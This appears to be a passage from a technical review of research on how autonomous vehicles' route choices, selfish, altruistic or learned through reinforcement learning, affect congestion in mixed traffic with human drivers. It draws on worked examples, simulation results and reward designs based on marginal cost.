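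An altruistic AV that switches from the route through A to the direct road adds 4.41 to its own travel time and saves the human drivers slightly less, 4.38 in total. The saving would be 4.89 if the human drivers kept to their routes. But for every 100 AVs that switch, about 22 more human drivers take the route across from A to B, which uses the congested first part of one route and the last part of the other.

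Total travel time therefore rises by less than 0.1% until AVs make up about 5% of traffic. In the original version of the network, where the direct road was more attractive, total travel time fell overall as the AV share rose, with some flat stretches. Full altruism reduced it by about 6%.

The same reasoning gives a general test for harm when the share of AVs is small, travel times are linear, and human drivers do not use the route with the lowest social cost. The AVs make things worse if the extra time on that route plus the resulting change in human drivers' travel time is positive. A planner can calculate this sum for a particular network without solving the whole game.

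Yi and Wei cite a 2020 proof by Brown and Marden that any rule that doesn't use knowledge of the network must worsen some networks if it improves others. They also cite a 2023 result by Hill and Brown that in some networks, even the smallest share of altruistic vehicles increases total travel time.

### One operator or many separate cars

Yi and Wei also find that, if travel times are convex, having one operator route all the altruistic AVs together would not help. The equilibria are the same as when each AV chooses its own route. If no single AV can lower total travel time by switching routes, then moving several at once cannot lower it either, as long as the human drivers stay on their routes.

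That last condition matters because the operator in this model takes the human drivers' routes as given. An operator who anticipated their reaction could do better. In the network where altruism backfired, it could spread its cars over the routes in the same proportions as the human drivers they replaced, which would leave total travel time unchanged.

A commercial fleet might instead minimize the total travel time of its own cars. Such a fleet is selfish as a group, but it still avoids crowding a road with its own cars. *The Penetration Rate Effect of Connected and Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Houshmand, Wollenstein-Betech and Cassandras, 2019) simulated such a fleet on a small textbook network and, with real traffic data, on part of the Eastern Massachusetts highway network. In the simulations, both the fleet and the other drivers saved time, and even a small fleet eased congestion.

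On the two roads above, a fleet of this kind would have no effect until it made up half the traffic. At 75%, the average trip would take 1.31 for the fleet and 1.17 for human drivers, both below the original 1.33. The fleet would achieve three quarters of the possible saving without making its passengers worse off. An altruistic fleet of the same size would achieve all of it, but only the human drivers would benefit. A large enough company would therefore achieve part of the saving out of self-interest, though no robotaxi company is near that size.

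### When AVs that use less road increase delay

So far, the AVs have differed from other cars only in their choice of route. Mehr and Horowitz's *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State* instead considers AVs that choose routes selfishly, like every other vehicle, but keep shorter headways and so increase road capacity. Total travel time can rise despite the added capacity.

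One example has three towns, A, B and C. The roads from A to B and from B to C each take one minute per unit of traffic. A direct road from A to C takes 90 minutes plus one minute per unit. There are 17 units of traffic from A to B, 90 from B to C, and 20 from A to C, which can travel either directly or through B. AVs then replace all the cars travelling from A to B, and each takes up a quarter of the road space of the car it replaces.

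| Trip | Traffic | Minutes per trip before | Minutes per trip after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 17 | 18 | 9.5 |
| A to C | 20 | 109 | 104.75 |
| B to C | 90 | 91 | 95.25 |
| Total travel time | 127 | 10,676 | 10,829 |

Before the change, only one unit of the A–C traffic goes through B. Once the AVs free up the first road, 5.25 units do, slowing the large group travelling from B to C. The total rises by 1.4%. If each AV instead took up 1/2.5 of a car's space, the total would still rise by 1.1%.

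This is a version of Braess's paradox, in which extra road capacity makes traffic slower because drivers respond to it selfishly. Making the AVs in the example altruistic would change nothing, because they have only one route; the A–C drivers would have to change theirs. If they all took the direct road, the total would fall to 10,372, below its original level. Mehr and Horowitz add that AVs may appear first in wealthy neighbourhoods, whose residents would then gain while others were delayed.

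They also prove that a higher share of AVs never increases total travel time if all traffic has the same origin and destination and AVs save the same proportion of space on every road. The AVs then have the same effect on congestion as a smaller number of ordinary cars. When traffic has several origins and destinations but the proportional saving is still the same on every road, total travel time can rise, by at most a third if travel times increase linearly with traffic.

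If AVs save more space on some roads than on others, total travel time can rise even with one origin and one destination. In an example where AVs save space only on a connecting road in the middle of the network, the published increase is 2.8% at a 10% share of AVs. That figure corresponds to AVs that take up a fiftieth of a normal car's space on that road. With the paper's stated capacities, which imply half the space, the increase is at most about 0.4%. A large increase in this network therefore requires an implausible difference in the space that AVs and normal cars take up.

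### How much worse selfish routing can be

The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the worst user equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. In the two-road example it is 1.33/1.25, or about 1.07. When all vehicles are alike and travel times are linear, it cannot exceed 4/3 on any network.

*Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2018) uses a two-road example to show that this limit disappears in mixed traffic. The first road always takes 1 unit of time. The second takes ζ times the number of human-driven cars on it, and AVs do not slow it. There is 1 unit of AVs and 1/ζ units of human-driven cars. If everyone is selfish, they all take the second road, which then takes 1 unit of time, and the total travel time is 1 + 1/ζ. The optimum sends the human drivers to the first road, where their trips still take 1, and the AVs to the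 second, where their trips take 0, so the total falls to 1/ζ.

Selfish routing is therefore ζ + 1 times worse than the optimum (100 times worse if ζ is 99), and ζ can be arbitrarily large. A few human drivers can deprive the AVs of a very large benefit while gaining nothing themselves. This is possible only because a human-driven car causes infinitely more congestion than an AV.

Real AVs take up road space. Pedarsani (2018), in *Control and Management of Urban Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, compares a standard lane capacity of 1,900 human-driven vehicles an hour with a projected 4,500 for vehicles linked by radio, a ratio of about 2.4. Let k be the largest such ratio on any road in the network, whether AVs need less space than other cars there or more. For linear travel times, Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2017), in *The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy*,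 prove that the price of anarchy is at most 4/(4 − k) if k is below 4. Their 2018 paper adds limits for larger k and for steeper travel-time curves, including the fourth-power curve that engineers often use.

| Space ratio k | Upper limit, linear travel times | Upper limit, fourth-power curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 34 |
| 2.5 | 2.67 | 84 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 551 |

Lazar and colleagues consider a k of 1 to 4 realistic. The limits in the last column are too high to be of much use for real traffic, but a weak proof does not fully explain them. In one example with the fourth-power curve and a k of 2.5, selfish routing is 39 times worse than the optimum because each type of vehicle ends up on the road where it takes up k times as much space as the other type. But the roads in that example take no time to travel when empty, which makes the ratio much larger than it could be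 on a real street.

The example also requires AVs to take up more space than other cars on some roads and less on others. That may be realistic, given how the headways of the recorded AVs described earlier varied with speed.

If AVs never need more space than other cars, selfish routing does less harm in the known examples. Suppose k is 4, with half a unit of human-driven cars and one unit of AVs. The travel time on one road is always 1. On the other, it is a third of the volume of AVs on that road plus four thirds of the volume of human-driven cars. Selfish vehicles all choose the second road, for a total travel time of 1.5. Moving the human-driven cars to the first road reduces the total to its minimum of 0.83, so the price of anarchy is 1.8.

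Altruistic AVs could not reach that optimum. Three quarters of them would move to the first road, but the human drivers would stay where they are, and the total would fall only to 1.31, achieving 28% of the possible saving. When human-driven cars cause most of the congestion, much of the remedy is to change their routes, for example with tolls, and altruistic AVs cannot substitute for that.

### Roads that jam

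In all these models, a road slows down gradually as traffic increases, without the capacity drop that occurs at real bottlenecks once a queue forms. *Altruistic Autonomy* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2018) includes such a drop for parallel roads. Travel time on each road is constant until the road reaches its maximum flow. If the road becomes overloaded, its flow falls and the travel time jumps.

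They illustrate this with routes out of Beverly Hills. Without congestion, Coldwater Canyon takes 25 minutes and the 405 freeway takes 30. Suppose 1,200 vehicles an hour want to make the trip and Coldwater can carry 1,000 (these flows are illustrative). If everyone is selfish, Coldwater jams until it also takes 30 minutes, because no one chooses the freeway until then. If 200 of the vehicles are AVs whose passengers accept a trip 20% longer than the quickest one, perhaps for a cheaper fare, those AVs can take the freeway. Coldwater then flows freely and everyone else saves five minutes.

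The AV passengers are no worse off than before, since their trip takes 30 minutes either way. A threshold still applies, because with only 150 AVs, the other 50 vehicles would be enough to jam Coldwater again. But here the threshold is 17%, and passing it brings the whole benefit at once.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that even slight altruism can reduce total travel time by an arbitrarily large factor in some networks. In their traffic simulations, travel time fell by a factor of four between the worst selfish equilibrium and the best equilibrium with altruistic AVs. Altruism accounted for only a factor of two. The remaining factor of two came from moving from the worst selfish equilibrium to the best one, and the theory does not explain how a city would get traffic to settle there.

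### Assumptions behind the results

The threshold in the two-road example depends on human drivers noticing small differences in travel time and responding fully. Suppose instead that they keep their old habits, with two thirds on the narrow road, and 10% of vehicles become altruistic AVs. The average trip immediately falls to 1.28, almost two thirds of the possible saving. As the drivers adjust over the following weeks, the whole gain disappears. A short trial, or a simulation that holds human behaviour fixed, could therefore make a small altruistic fleet look much more useful than it would be in the long run. Real drivers probably adjust to some extent, but not fully.

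The models also assume a fixed amount of traffic. If 50% of the original traffic is altruistic AVs, the narrow road takes 1.0 instead of 1.33, and the shorter trip may attract people who used to travel at other times or by train. About 10% more traffic, all of it human drivers on the narrow road, would raise the average travel time back to 1.33.

*Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes part of this assumption. The number of people travelling between two places stays fixed, but they choose between driving alone and hailing a car based on price, travel time and wait. Competing companies run mixed fleets for profit, and their empty cars add to traffic on the way to pick up passengers. An AV with a passenger may take a longer route, up to a set limit. Hou, Wang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, but the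 model is too complicated to yield simple thresholds like those above.

Altruistic AVs also need to estimate how much delay they cause. In the two-road example, errors in this estimate do little harm. If there are enough AVs, they still achieve 89% of the possible saving when their estimate is half or twice the true delay. Errors matter more in the network where altruism backfired. The AVs there used the exact delays, and their only error was to assume that human drivers would stay on their routes.

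Finally, most of the models treat each road separately. Lazar and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, because a queue on one road can block the roads that feed it. The AV's true marginal cost then includes delay on roads it never uses, so a formula based only on the roads along its route would underestimate that cost.

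## Simulated fleets that learn their routes

The theory of altruistic routing describes the pattern of route choices that traffic settles into, but not how vehicles reach it. A group at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, Poland, studies that process by simulating human drivers and AVs that choose routes each day and learn from the results. The simulated AVs differ from the human-driven vehicles only in how they choose a route.

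### How the simulations work

Each simulated day consists of one commute. Every driver has a fixed origin, destination and departure time, and picks one of a few fixed routes. Human drivers remember an expected travel time for each route and update it after driving there:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × today's travel time

If α is 0.2, a driver who expects a route to take 15 minutes but takes 20 will expect 16 next time. Estimates for the other routes stay the same. Drivers mostly take the route that seems best to them, but their tastes differ and they sometimes try another.

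Depending on the study, the researchers let the human drivers settle for 100 to 1,000 days. They then replace some drivers with AVs that make the same trips. Before leaving, each AV gets information about vehicles that left earlier, and after the trip it receives a reward. For a selfish AV, a shorter trip means a higher reward. Over thousands of days, the AVs learn which choices earn higher rewards, and the researchers compare travel times with those of the all-human period.

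Travel times usually come from SUMO, an open-source program that simulates each vehicle's movement, including queues at junctions. RouteRL (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) connects SUMO to models of human route choice and to standard learning algorithms. It gives AVs the same acceleration and gaps as human drivers, so any change in travel times comes from routing alone.

In one demonstration on Manhattan's streets, AVs with every objective arrived earlier than human drivers, but their advantage shrank as the AVs' share rose from 12.5% to 20%. This advantage is relative to human drivers on the same days, not to the period before the AVs were introduced.

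### A coordinated fleet at a two-road bottleneck

Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, use a central operator instead of AVs that learn. Every day, the operator predicts exactly how many human drivers will take each road, then divides its fleet between the roads to suit its objective. The results therefore show what a fleet could do with perfect information.

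In the default case, 1,000 drivers choose between two roads across a river. Road A is short but has little capacity, and road B is longer and wider. With q vehicles on a road, the travel times in minutes are

t(A) = 5·[1 + (q/500)²]

t(B) = 15·[1 + (q/800)²]

Each human driver has a fixed taste that makes a road seem longer or shorter than it is, by an amount with a standard deviation of about 6 minutes. After 200 days, the operator takes over a share of the vehicles. The simulation runs for another 200 days, and the researchers compare the last 100 days with the 100 just before the takeover.

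The simulated fleet has one of five objectives. A selfish fleet minimizes its own total travel time, and an altruistic fleet (called "social" in the paper) minimizes everyone's. A third fleet minimizes only the human drivers' time, ignoring its own passengers' time. A malicious fleet maximizes the human drivers' time. A "disruptive" fleet does the same but also counts its own time, at a ninth of the weight.

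The next table shows the average trip for the first three objectives. The figures are calculated from the paper's formulas, not taken from its simulations, and assume that human drivers have learned both travel times correctly.

| Fleet's objective | Fleet's share | Human drivers | Fleet | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fleet | 0% | 15.1 min | – | 15.1 min |
| Own time (selfish) | 10% | 15.3 min | 14.2 min | 15.2 min |
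| Own time (selfish) | 50% | 14.8 min | 15.2 min | 15.0 min |
| Everyone's time (altruistic) | 10% | 14.6 min | 18.1 min | 14.9 min |
| Everyone's time (altruistic) | 50% | 13.7 min | 15.9 min | 14.8 min |
| Human drivers' time only | 10% | 14.6 min | 18.1 min | 14.9 min |
| Human drivers' time only | 50% | 10.4 min | 22.2 min | 16.3 min |

A selfish fleet with 10% of the vehicles sends all of them along road A. Its passengers save 55 seconds on average, while human drivers lose 15. Before the fleet arrived, a trip took 13.8 minutes on road A and 17.6 on road B, and a third of drivers took road B because of their personal tastes. The fleet's trips on road A take 14.2 minutes, so passengers who already used that road are slower than before, and only those whom the fleet moved off road B save time. They are better off if their taste for road B came from misjudging the travel times, but they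 may not be if they liked its scenery or easier driving.

As a selfish fleet grows, its cars increasingly delay one another on road A, so it sends some of them along road B. This leaves more room on road A for human drivers. In the simulations of Jamróz and colleagues, fleet cars are faster than human drivers when the fleet's share is below about 25%, and slower when it is above that. The paper is inconsistent on whether a large selfish fleet still beats the travel times from before the takeover. In the calculation, the fleet's passengers are about five seconds slower than before at a 50% share, and slightly faster at 80%.

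The altruistic fleet reduces total travel time even when it has only 10% of the vehicles. In the two-road theory described earlier, a small altruistic fleet made no difference because human drivers took every place it gave up on the faster road. Here, some drivers prefer road B enough to stay on it. When the 10% fleet moves to road B, about 66 vehicles leave road A and human drivers fill only about 39 of their places. A fleet with about 22% of the vehicles can bring total travel time down to the optimum. However, the 10% fleet's passengers travel a fifth longer than before, so a company would struggle to sell the service without a discount.

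Serving only the human drivers is a poor goal for a large fleet. A fleet that makes up half the vehicles cuts the human drivers' average trip to 10.4 minutes, but it sends all its own cars along road B, where they take more than twice as long. The average trip for everyone is then longer than with no fleet.

Small malicious and disruptive fleets behave much like the selfish one, because filling the quick road also delays most human drivers. Large ones can make traffic oscillate, because the operator reassigns its cars instantly while human drivers need many days to revise their estimates. The fleet can therefore repeatedly leave human drivers on the slower road. This can lengthen everyone's trips, including the fleet's own.

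Jamróz and colleagues also varied the human drivers and the amount of traffic, keeping the fleet selfish. When human drivers chose almost entirely by travel time, a large fleet shortened everyone's trips, and human drivers gained the most. When human drivers' tastes varied more, the fleet gained more and human drivers tended to lose slightly. In light traffic, human drivers lost more as the fleet grew. In very heavy traffic, with up to twice as many vehicles as the two roads' combined capacity, belonging to the fleet made little difference.

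In a final experiment, drivers could join or leave the fleet every day. They considered switching only if they expected to save more than a minute, and they switched with 50% probability if they expected to save ten. When the fleet offered no benefit besides travel time, a selfish fleet typically ended up with about 20% of the vehicles, and at that size it gained at the human drivers' expense. Malicious and disruptive fleets ended up with the largest shares, because they made private driving slower, which gave people a reason to join.

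Jamróz and colleagues conclude that an operator might prefer such a strategy to ordinary selfish routing. Their result is more a warning about incentives than a prediction, since the switching model is simple and includes only one fleet. To benefit, a real company's vehicles would also have to make up a large share of the traffic at a bottleneck.

### Six objectives in a small town

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, by Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2024), models AVs that learn separately instead of an all-knowing operator. It simulates 1,200 drivers on the street network of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. They travel between two origins and two destinations, with three routes for each origin-destination pair.

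The human drivers first commuted for 1,000 days. AVs then replaced 377 of them (31%) and learned for 3,000 days while the remaining human drivers' habits stayed fixed. This phase represents training in a simulator before release. In the final 2,000 days, both groups learned. Each AV used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the reward for each route from other drivers' recent choices.

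The table compares the last 100 days with the last 100 before the AVs arrived. Negative figures mean shorter trips.

| What each AV minimizes | AVs | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own time (selfish) | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Own time and other AVs' time (collaborative) | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Own time, while maximizing human drivers' time (competitive) | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
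| Own time and everyone's time (social) | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Everyone's time (altruistic) | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Nothing, but maximizes human drivers' time (malicious) | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The first four objectives produced nearly the same result. AVs crowded onto the best routes and saved time, some human drivers moved to worse ones, and the average trip became slightly shorter. The 0.7% loss to human drivers was only about a second, since the routes take between 40 seconds and just over three minutes without traffic. The loss varied across the town, and on some trips human drivers lost no time or even saved some.

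The "social" AVs behaved like selfish ones because of their reward. Half of it was the AV's own travel time, and half was the average travel time of all vehicles that left within five minutes of it. If there are 300 such vehicles and an AV delays them by 30 seconds in total, the average rises by only a tenth of a second. A second of someone else's delay therefore counts only about 1/300 as much as a second of the AV's own, so in terms of the weight β used earlier, these AVs were almost entirely selfish.

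The altruistic AVs were meant to shorten everyone's trips, but they made the average trip 7% longer. The objective was achievable, since the coordinated fleet at the two-road bottleneck met it easily, but these AVs failed to learn it. Each was rewarded only for the average travel time, which hundreds of other vehicles also changed every day, so the reward barely reflected whether the AV's own choice had helped. Many of these AVs ended up on slow routes with little benefit to others. A reward based on marginal cost avoids the problem by measuring each AV's own effect. The Csömör result is therefore evidence against this way of training altruistic AVs, but little evidence of what well-trained ones would do.

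### When many AVs learn at once

A single AV can learn the best route if traffic behaves much the same way every day. When many AVs learn at once, each one's experience goes out of date as the others change their choices. Suppose a short route stays quick only if no more than five of ten AVs use it. An AV that takes it on a day when only two others do learns that the route is quick. The other AVs learn the same thing, and soon nine AVs use the route and it is no longer quick. The AVs must also try routes at random to learn, which adds further disturbance.

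Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, tested how serious this is in a very small case. They simulated 22 vehicles, ten of them AVs, on a network with two routes, and tried seven standard learning algorithms over 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years of daily commuting. The AVs often failed to settle on the best choices or took very long to do so, and problems appeared with as few as three to five AVs learning together. The ten AVs had only 1,024 possible combinations of routes, whereas 414 AVs with four routes each have more than 10²⁴⁹.

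Some algorithms have each AV learn only from its own trips, and others train the AVs together on a common reward. Neither type was always better in the demonstrations that accompany RouteRL. Q-learning, with each AV learning independently, did best with 20 selfish AVs among 100 drivers in Ingolstadt, while a method that divides a shared reward among the AVs did best with 40 malicious AVs among 100 drivers in Cologne.

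*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark of 29 real street networks with realistic travel demand for comparing algorithms on larger networks. The main tests switched 40% of drivers to AVs in Ingolstadt and two French towns, St. Arnoult and Provins. They compared four learning algorithms with three simple alternatives: choosing as human drivers do, choosing at random, and always taking the route fastest on empty roads. Despite long, compute-intensive training, the algorithms rarely outperformed the human drivers.

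Human drivers are hard to beat here because they have already had many days to settle on their routes. At an exact user equilibrium, a lone selfish AV could not have a shorter travel time than the driver it replaced. It can gain only where human drivers misjudge travel times or choose routes by personal preference, as on road B in the two-road simulation. A group of AVs can also gain by coordinating, but AVs that learn separately have to discover how to do so.

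In 2026, AVs trained by the same group did beat the human drivers they replaced. Psarou and colleagues trained selfish AVs in a simulation of Ingolstadt with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes a choice more likely when a high reward follows it. When 40% of the 1,035 vehicles were AVs, the AVs' trips were 3.7% shorter than those of the drivers they had replaced, and the average trip across all vehicles was 0.5% shorter. The remaining human drivers bore the 1.7% loss described earlier. AVs that learn separately can therefore gain an advantage in a real street network, although training took 10,000 simulated days, the equivalent of 27 years of daily commuting.

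### Learning on live streets or in a simulator

How much this instability matters depends on where the AVs learn. One run of the Csömör experiment simulated 6,000 days in about 18 hours. On live streets, the same learning would have been slow and disruptive. The AVs at first chose almost all their routes at random, and the random share then fell by 0.2% a day. After a year of daily commuting, they would still have been choosing nearly half their routes at random. No taxi company could offer such a service, so an operator would surely do most of the training offline.

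In *Position*, a revised version of the 2025 paper, Psarou, Akman and colleagues report the same learning problems in more complex networks. They argue that offline training cannot fully solve these problems because no accurate model of human route choice exists. AVs trained against an inaccurate model would have to keep learning after release, while human drivers adapted to them unpredictably. They recommend that city authorities work with machine-learning researchers to monitor and evaluate the routing algorithms that companies propose.

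In the Csömör experiment, the pre-trained AVs' learning became steadier in most cases when they met human drivers who were learning again. This is somewhat reassuring, but those drivers followed the same model as during training, so the experiment did not test what happens when the model is wrong. A better test would be to train the AVs against one model of human behaviour and release them among drivers who follow another.

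The argument also assumes that companies will use multi-agent reinforcement learning to route their cars. An operator could instead forecast travel times from live traffic data and calculate routes from those forecasts. It would still have to predict how human drivers respond, but it would not need to send cars down bad routes to identify them.

### What a fixed commute leaves out

The simulated commute repeats with the same travellers, departure times and routes. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) describes how SUMO can vary travel times somewhat even when route choices are identical. But the AVs face no school holidays, roadworks or unusual demand, so they can do well by memorizing a good route for one trip at one time of day, which is easier than a robotaxi fleet's task.

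In the 2026 experiments, an AV received estimates of travel times based on earlier vehicles with the same origin and destination. The Provins network had 523 vehicles and 517 different pairs of origin and destination, so on a given day at most six vehicles had an earlier vehicle to learn from. The rest could learn little more than a fixed choice of route. An AV with live data from the whole town might do much better, and might also affect human drivers differently.

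Human drivers in the two-road model are at a similar disadvantage, because they know only the travel times they have experienced, while the operator knows everything. Many real drivers use navigation apps that warn them about delays on other roads. Jamróz and colleagues acknowledge that better information could help human drivers, and their results suggest that a selfish fleet gains less from drivers who choose mainly by travel time. But they also expect a fleet to have more opportunities in real street networks than on two roads, because it could use routes that human drivers never consider. The later simulations hardly test this, since they offer only three or four routes per trip. Vehicles also cannot change route on the way, so neither the fleet nor human drivers can react to a queue ahead.

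Demand is fixed, as in the routing theory, so faster roads attract no extra drivers. Departure times are fixed too, so nobody can avoid the rush hour, although the choice of departure time could matter more than the choice of route. On road A at the two-road bottleneck, a trip takes almost 14 minutes with the usual traffic and 5 on an empty road. A traveller who could leave before the rush would therefore save far more than the 55 seconds that the small selfish fleet saves its passengers. An operator could also delay non-urgent trips, or move empty cars outside the rush hour, without sending any passenger on a slower route.

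## Rewarding vehicles for delaying others less

In Csömör, AVs meant to shorten everyone's trips failed to learn how, because no single vehicle's choice noticeably changed the average travel time. The Kraków group has since tried a reward based on each AV's effect on other vehicles. This is the most direct test of socially aware routing so far, though all the vehicles are simulated.

### How the reward works

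After each simulated day, an AV receives the reward

r = −(own travel time) − β × (marginal cost)

An AV's marginal cost is the total delay it causes everyone else. To measure it, the researchers simulate the same day again without that AV. All other vehicles keep their routes and the simulator uses the same random numbers, so the missing AV is the only difference. They then add up the changes in everyone else's travel time.

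In the earlier example of a road with 100 vehicles, removing one vehicle shortens the other 99 trips from 20 minutes to 19.9, so that vehicle's marginal cost is 9.9 minutes.

### Tolls and difference rewards

The idea of charging for marginal cost goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) credits Beckmann and colleagues with the 1956 result that a marginal-cost toll turns the system optimum into a user equilibrium. London, Stockholm, Singapore and Bergen charge drivers for congestion, though in simpler ways.

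*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through a small case. One road always takes 1 unit of time, and the other takes x, the share of traffic on it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, so every trip takes 1. With a toll of x, the second road's total cost in time and toll is 2x, so half of the drivers switch to the first road and the average trip time falls to 0.75. Better learning cannot achieve this reduction without the toll, because selfish vehicles that learn perfectly still all take the second road.

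An AV with a β of 1 chooses routes as if it had to pay the full toll, and an AV with a smaller β chooses as if it had to pay part of it. AVs don't actually pay the toll, and human drivers choose routes without one. Yi and Wei note that Pigou's guarantee fails when only some of the traffic accounts for marginal cost.

Even if everyone paid, the outcome could be poor. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) studies a finite number of vehicles. As in the rerun calculation, the toll on a road is the number of other vehicles there times the delay that one more adds to each. In one example, the toll raises the total cost of the worst equilibrium from 2 to 6. The optimum is still an equilibrium, but the vehicles may settle on a worse one.

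A fixed toll also depends on how much traffic the planner expects. On the two roads above, a planner who expects a quarter of the actual traffic sets the toll at 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the average trip takes 0.81 instead of 0.75. Rerunning the day avoids this error during training because it uses the day's actual traffic. If demand changes after training, the AVs' learned choices can become outdated, just as a fixed toll can.

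Researchers who train groups of software agents use almost the same formula for a different reason. In *Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion*, Tumer, Welch and Agogino (2008) observe that combinations of choices, such as departure times, can be bad even when no single choice is bad in itself. A difference reward isolates an agent's own effect by taking the system's score and subtracting the score it would have had without that agent. If the score is negative total travel time, the difference reward is the formula above with β = 1.

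Suppose an AV's route adds 30 seconds to total travel time, while other vehicles' choices change the total by 500 seconds from day to day. An AV that learns from the total could need months to detect its own effect. The difference reward compares two versions of the same day, so the 500 seconds cancel out and only the AV's 30 seconds remain.

### A network with nothing to sacrifice

*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports the group's first test, on the two-route network where selfish AVs had already learned poorly. Vehicles on the shorter route have to give way to those on the longer one where the routes meet. Over 200 days, the human drivers all settled on the shorter route. Ten of them then switched to AVs, leaving 12 human drivers.

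The researchers built this network so that its user equilibrium is also its system optimum, which they acknowledge is rare. Everyone does best when all vehicles take the shorter route, so a socially aware AV gives up nothing by considering others. The experiment therefore tests whether the reward helps AVs learn, not whether altruism improves traffic.

The AVs learned with three standard algorithms. The table gives average travel times after training, in seconds, for the version where the same choices always led to the same traffic.

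| Algorithm | AVs: selfish | AVs: socially aware | Human drivers, with selfish AVs | Human drivers, with socially aware AVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | 65.7 | 57.9 | 65.1 | 51.2 |
| Multi-agent proximal policy optimization | 62.0 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 51.1 |
| Independent deep Q-learning | 64.1 | 59.2 | 70.3 | 51.7 |

With the social reward, AVs' trips were 7% to 12% shorter and human drivers' trips were 21% to 26% shorter. Results were similar when traffic varied at random. With the first two algorithms, the AVs came close to the best pattern after about 100 simulated days, whereas the selfish AVs never reached it. But the human drivers had found this pattern before any AVs arrived, so the socially aware AVs mostly avoided the damage that the selfish ones caused while failing to learn.

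The social reward helped because AVs on the longer route delay others at the junction. In one sampled day, an AV on the shorter route lost 21 seconds giving way to one AV and 9.6 seconds to another, which had set off later. A selfish AV on the longer route is unaffected by the delay it causes, but the social reward penalizes that delay, which pushes the AV towards the shorter route.

The weight on other vehicles' delay, β, was extreme at 200. The formula capped each delayed vehicle's contribution at 1 before weighting, and a delay of 3 seconds counted almost as much as one of 20. Even so, delaying one other vehicle by a few seconds reduced an AV's reward as much as adding more than three minutes to its own trip of about one minute. These AVs were close to fully altruistic, which was harmless only because their interests agreed with everyone else's.

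The researchers also checked all 1,024 combinations of the AVs' routes and found the same single equilibrium with the social weight β at zero and at values up to 100. They suggest that their proof of this extends easily to larger networks. But the proof assumes that whichever route is faster for an AV is also better for everyone else. On most real networks, the faster route is sometimes worse for others, and a large enough β should then change the AVs' choices.

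### Ten AVs in Saint-Arnoult

The same paper includes a test on the street network of Saint-Arnoult in France, where the user equilibrium and the system optimum differ. Ten of the 111 vehicles were AVs, which each had three possible routes and learned for 300 simulated days with a β of 0.3.

With the social reward, total travel time for the whole town fell by about 5 seconds, or 0.02%, from 27,493.92 seconds to 27,488.84. This drop is smaller than the 16-second spread between runs with selfish AVs. Six of the ten AVs had shorter trips and four had longer ones. The AVs together saved about 7 seconds, nearly all of it on one AV's trip, so the human drivers together lost about 2 seconds.

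In another version, the AVs counted only the delay they caused one another. Those AVs saved about 4 seconds in total, the human drivers lost about 5, and total travel time was slightly higher than with selfish AVs. All these differences are too small to mean much. With 111 vehicles spread over about 2,000 road segments, there was probably little congestion for better routing to relieve.

### Results in Ingolstadt and Provins

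The October 2026 study by Psarou and colleagues is a much better test because it has more traffic, more AVs and longer training. It simulates 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt and 523 in Provins, with four routes for each trip. The human drivers learned for 300 days and then stopped learning, while the AVs that replaced some of them trained for 10,000 days.

The next table shows how travel times in Ingolstadt changed between the all-human period and the period when 40% of vehicles were AVs. Negative figures mean shorter trips, and figures in brackets are standard deviations across three runs.

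| AVs' reward | Human drivers | AVs | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (β = 0) | +1.66% (0.19) | −3.74% (0.75) | −0.50% (0.41) |
| Socially aware (β = 0.1) | +1.06% (0.17) | −3.79% (0.71) | −0.88% (0.39) |

The social reward cut the human drivers' delay by a little over a third, from 20 seconds to 13 on a 20-minute trip. The difference of 0.6 percentage points is about three times the spread between runs, so it is probably real, although three runs are very few.

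Psarou and colleagues also conclude that the AVs themselves are better off when they are socially aware, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The AVs' extra gain is 0.05 percentage points, or about half a second on a 20-minute trip, while the spread between runs is more than ten times as large. The averages and spreads cannot show whether the gain is consistent, but comparing runs in pairs might, if each socially aware run began from the same simulated conditions as a selfish one.

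A more cautious reading is that this much social awareness did not measurably lengthen the AVs' travel times. This is plausible in theory, because when two routes take a selfish AV about equally long, switching to the less congested one adds almost no time to its trip and saves time for others. Many of those others are also AVs, so as a group the AVs regain some of the time they give up individually.

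The overall improvement across AVs and human drivers, 0.38 percentage points, is also uncertain because it is about as large as the spread between runs. However, most of that spread comes from the AVs' travel times, while about 95% of the improvement comes from the human drivers, whose results varied much less. The overall gain is therefore probably real but small, about 5 seconds on a 20-minute trip.

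In both cities and at every penetration rate that Psarou and colleagues tested, selfish AVs lengthened human drivers' trips and shortened their own. With a β of 0.1, the human drivers' loss was always smaller, and the AVs' trips were slightly shorter on average. This consistency makes it less likely that the human drivers' benefit in Ingolstadt was a fluke.

The simulation may overstate the benefit of the social reward because its human drivers have fixed habits. Real drivers would start to use quick streets that socially aware AVs freed up and would move away from streets that selfish AVs filled. Running the simulation for another few hundred days with human learning switched back on would show how much of the 0.6-point difference remains.

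### Why a larger β made traffic worse

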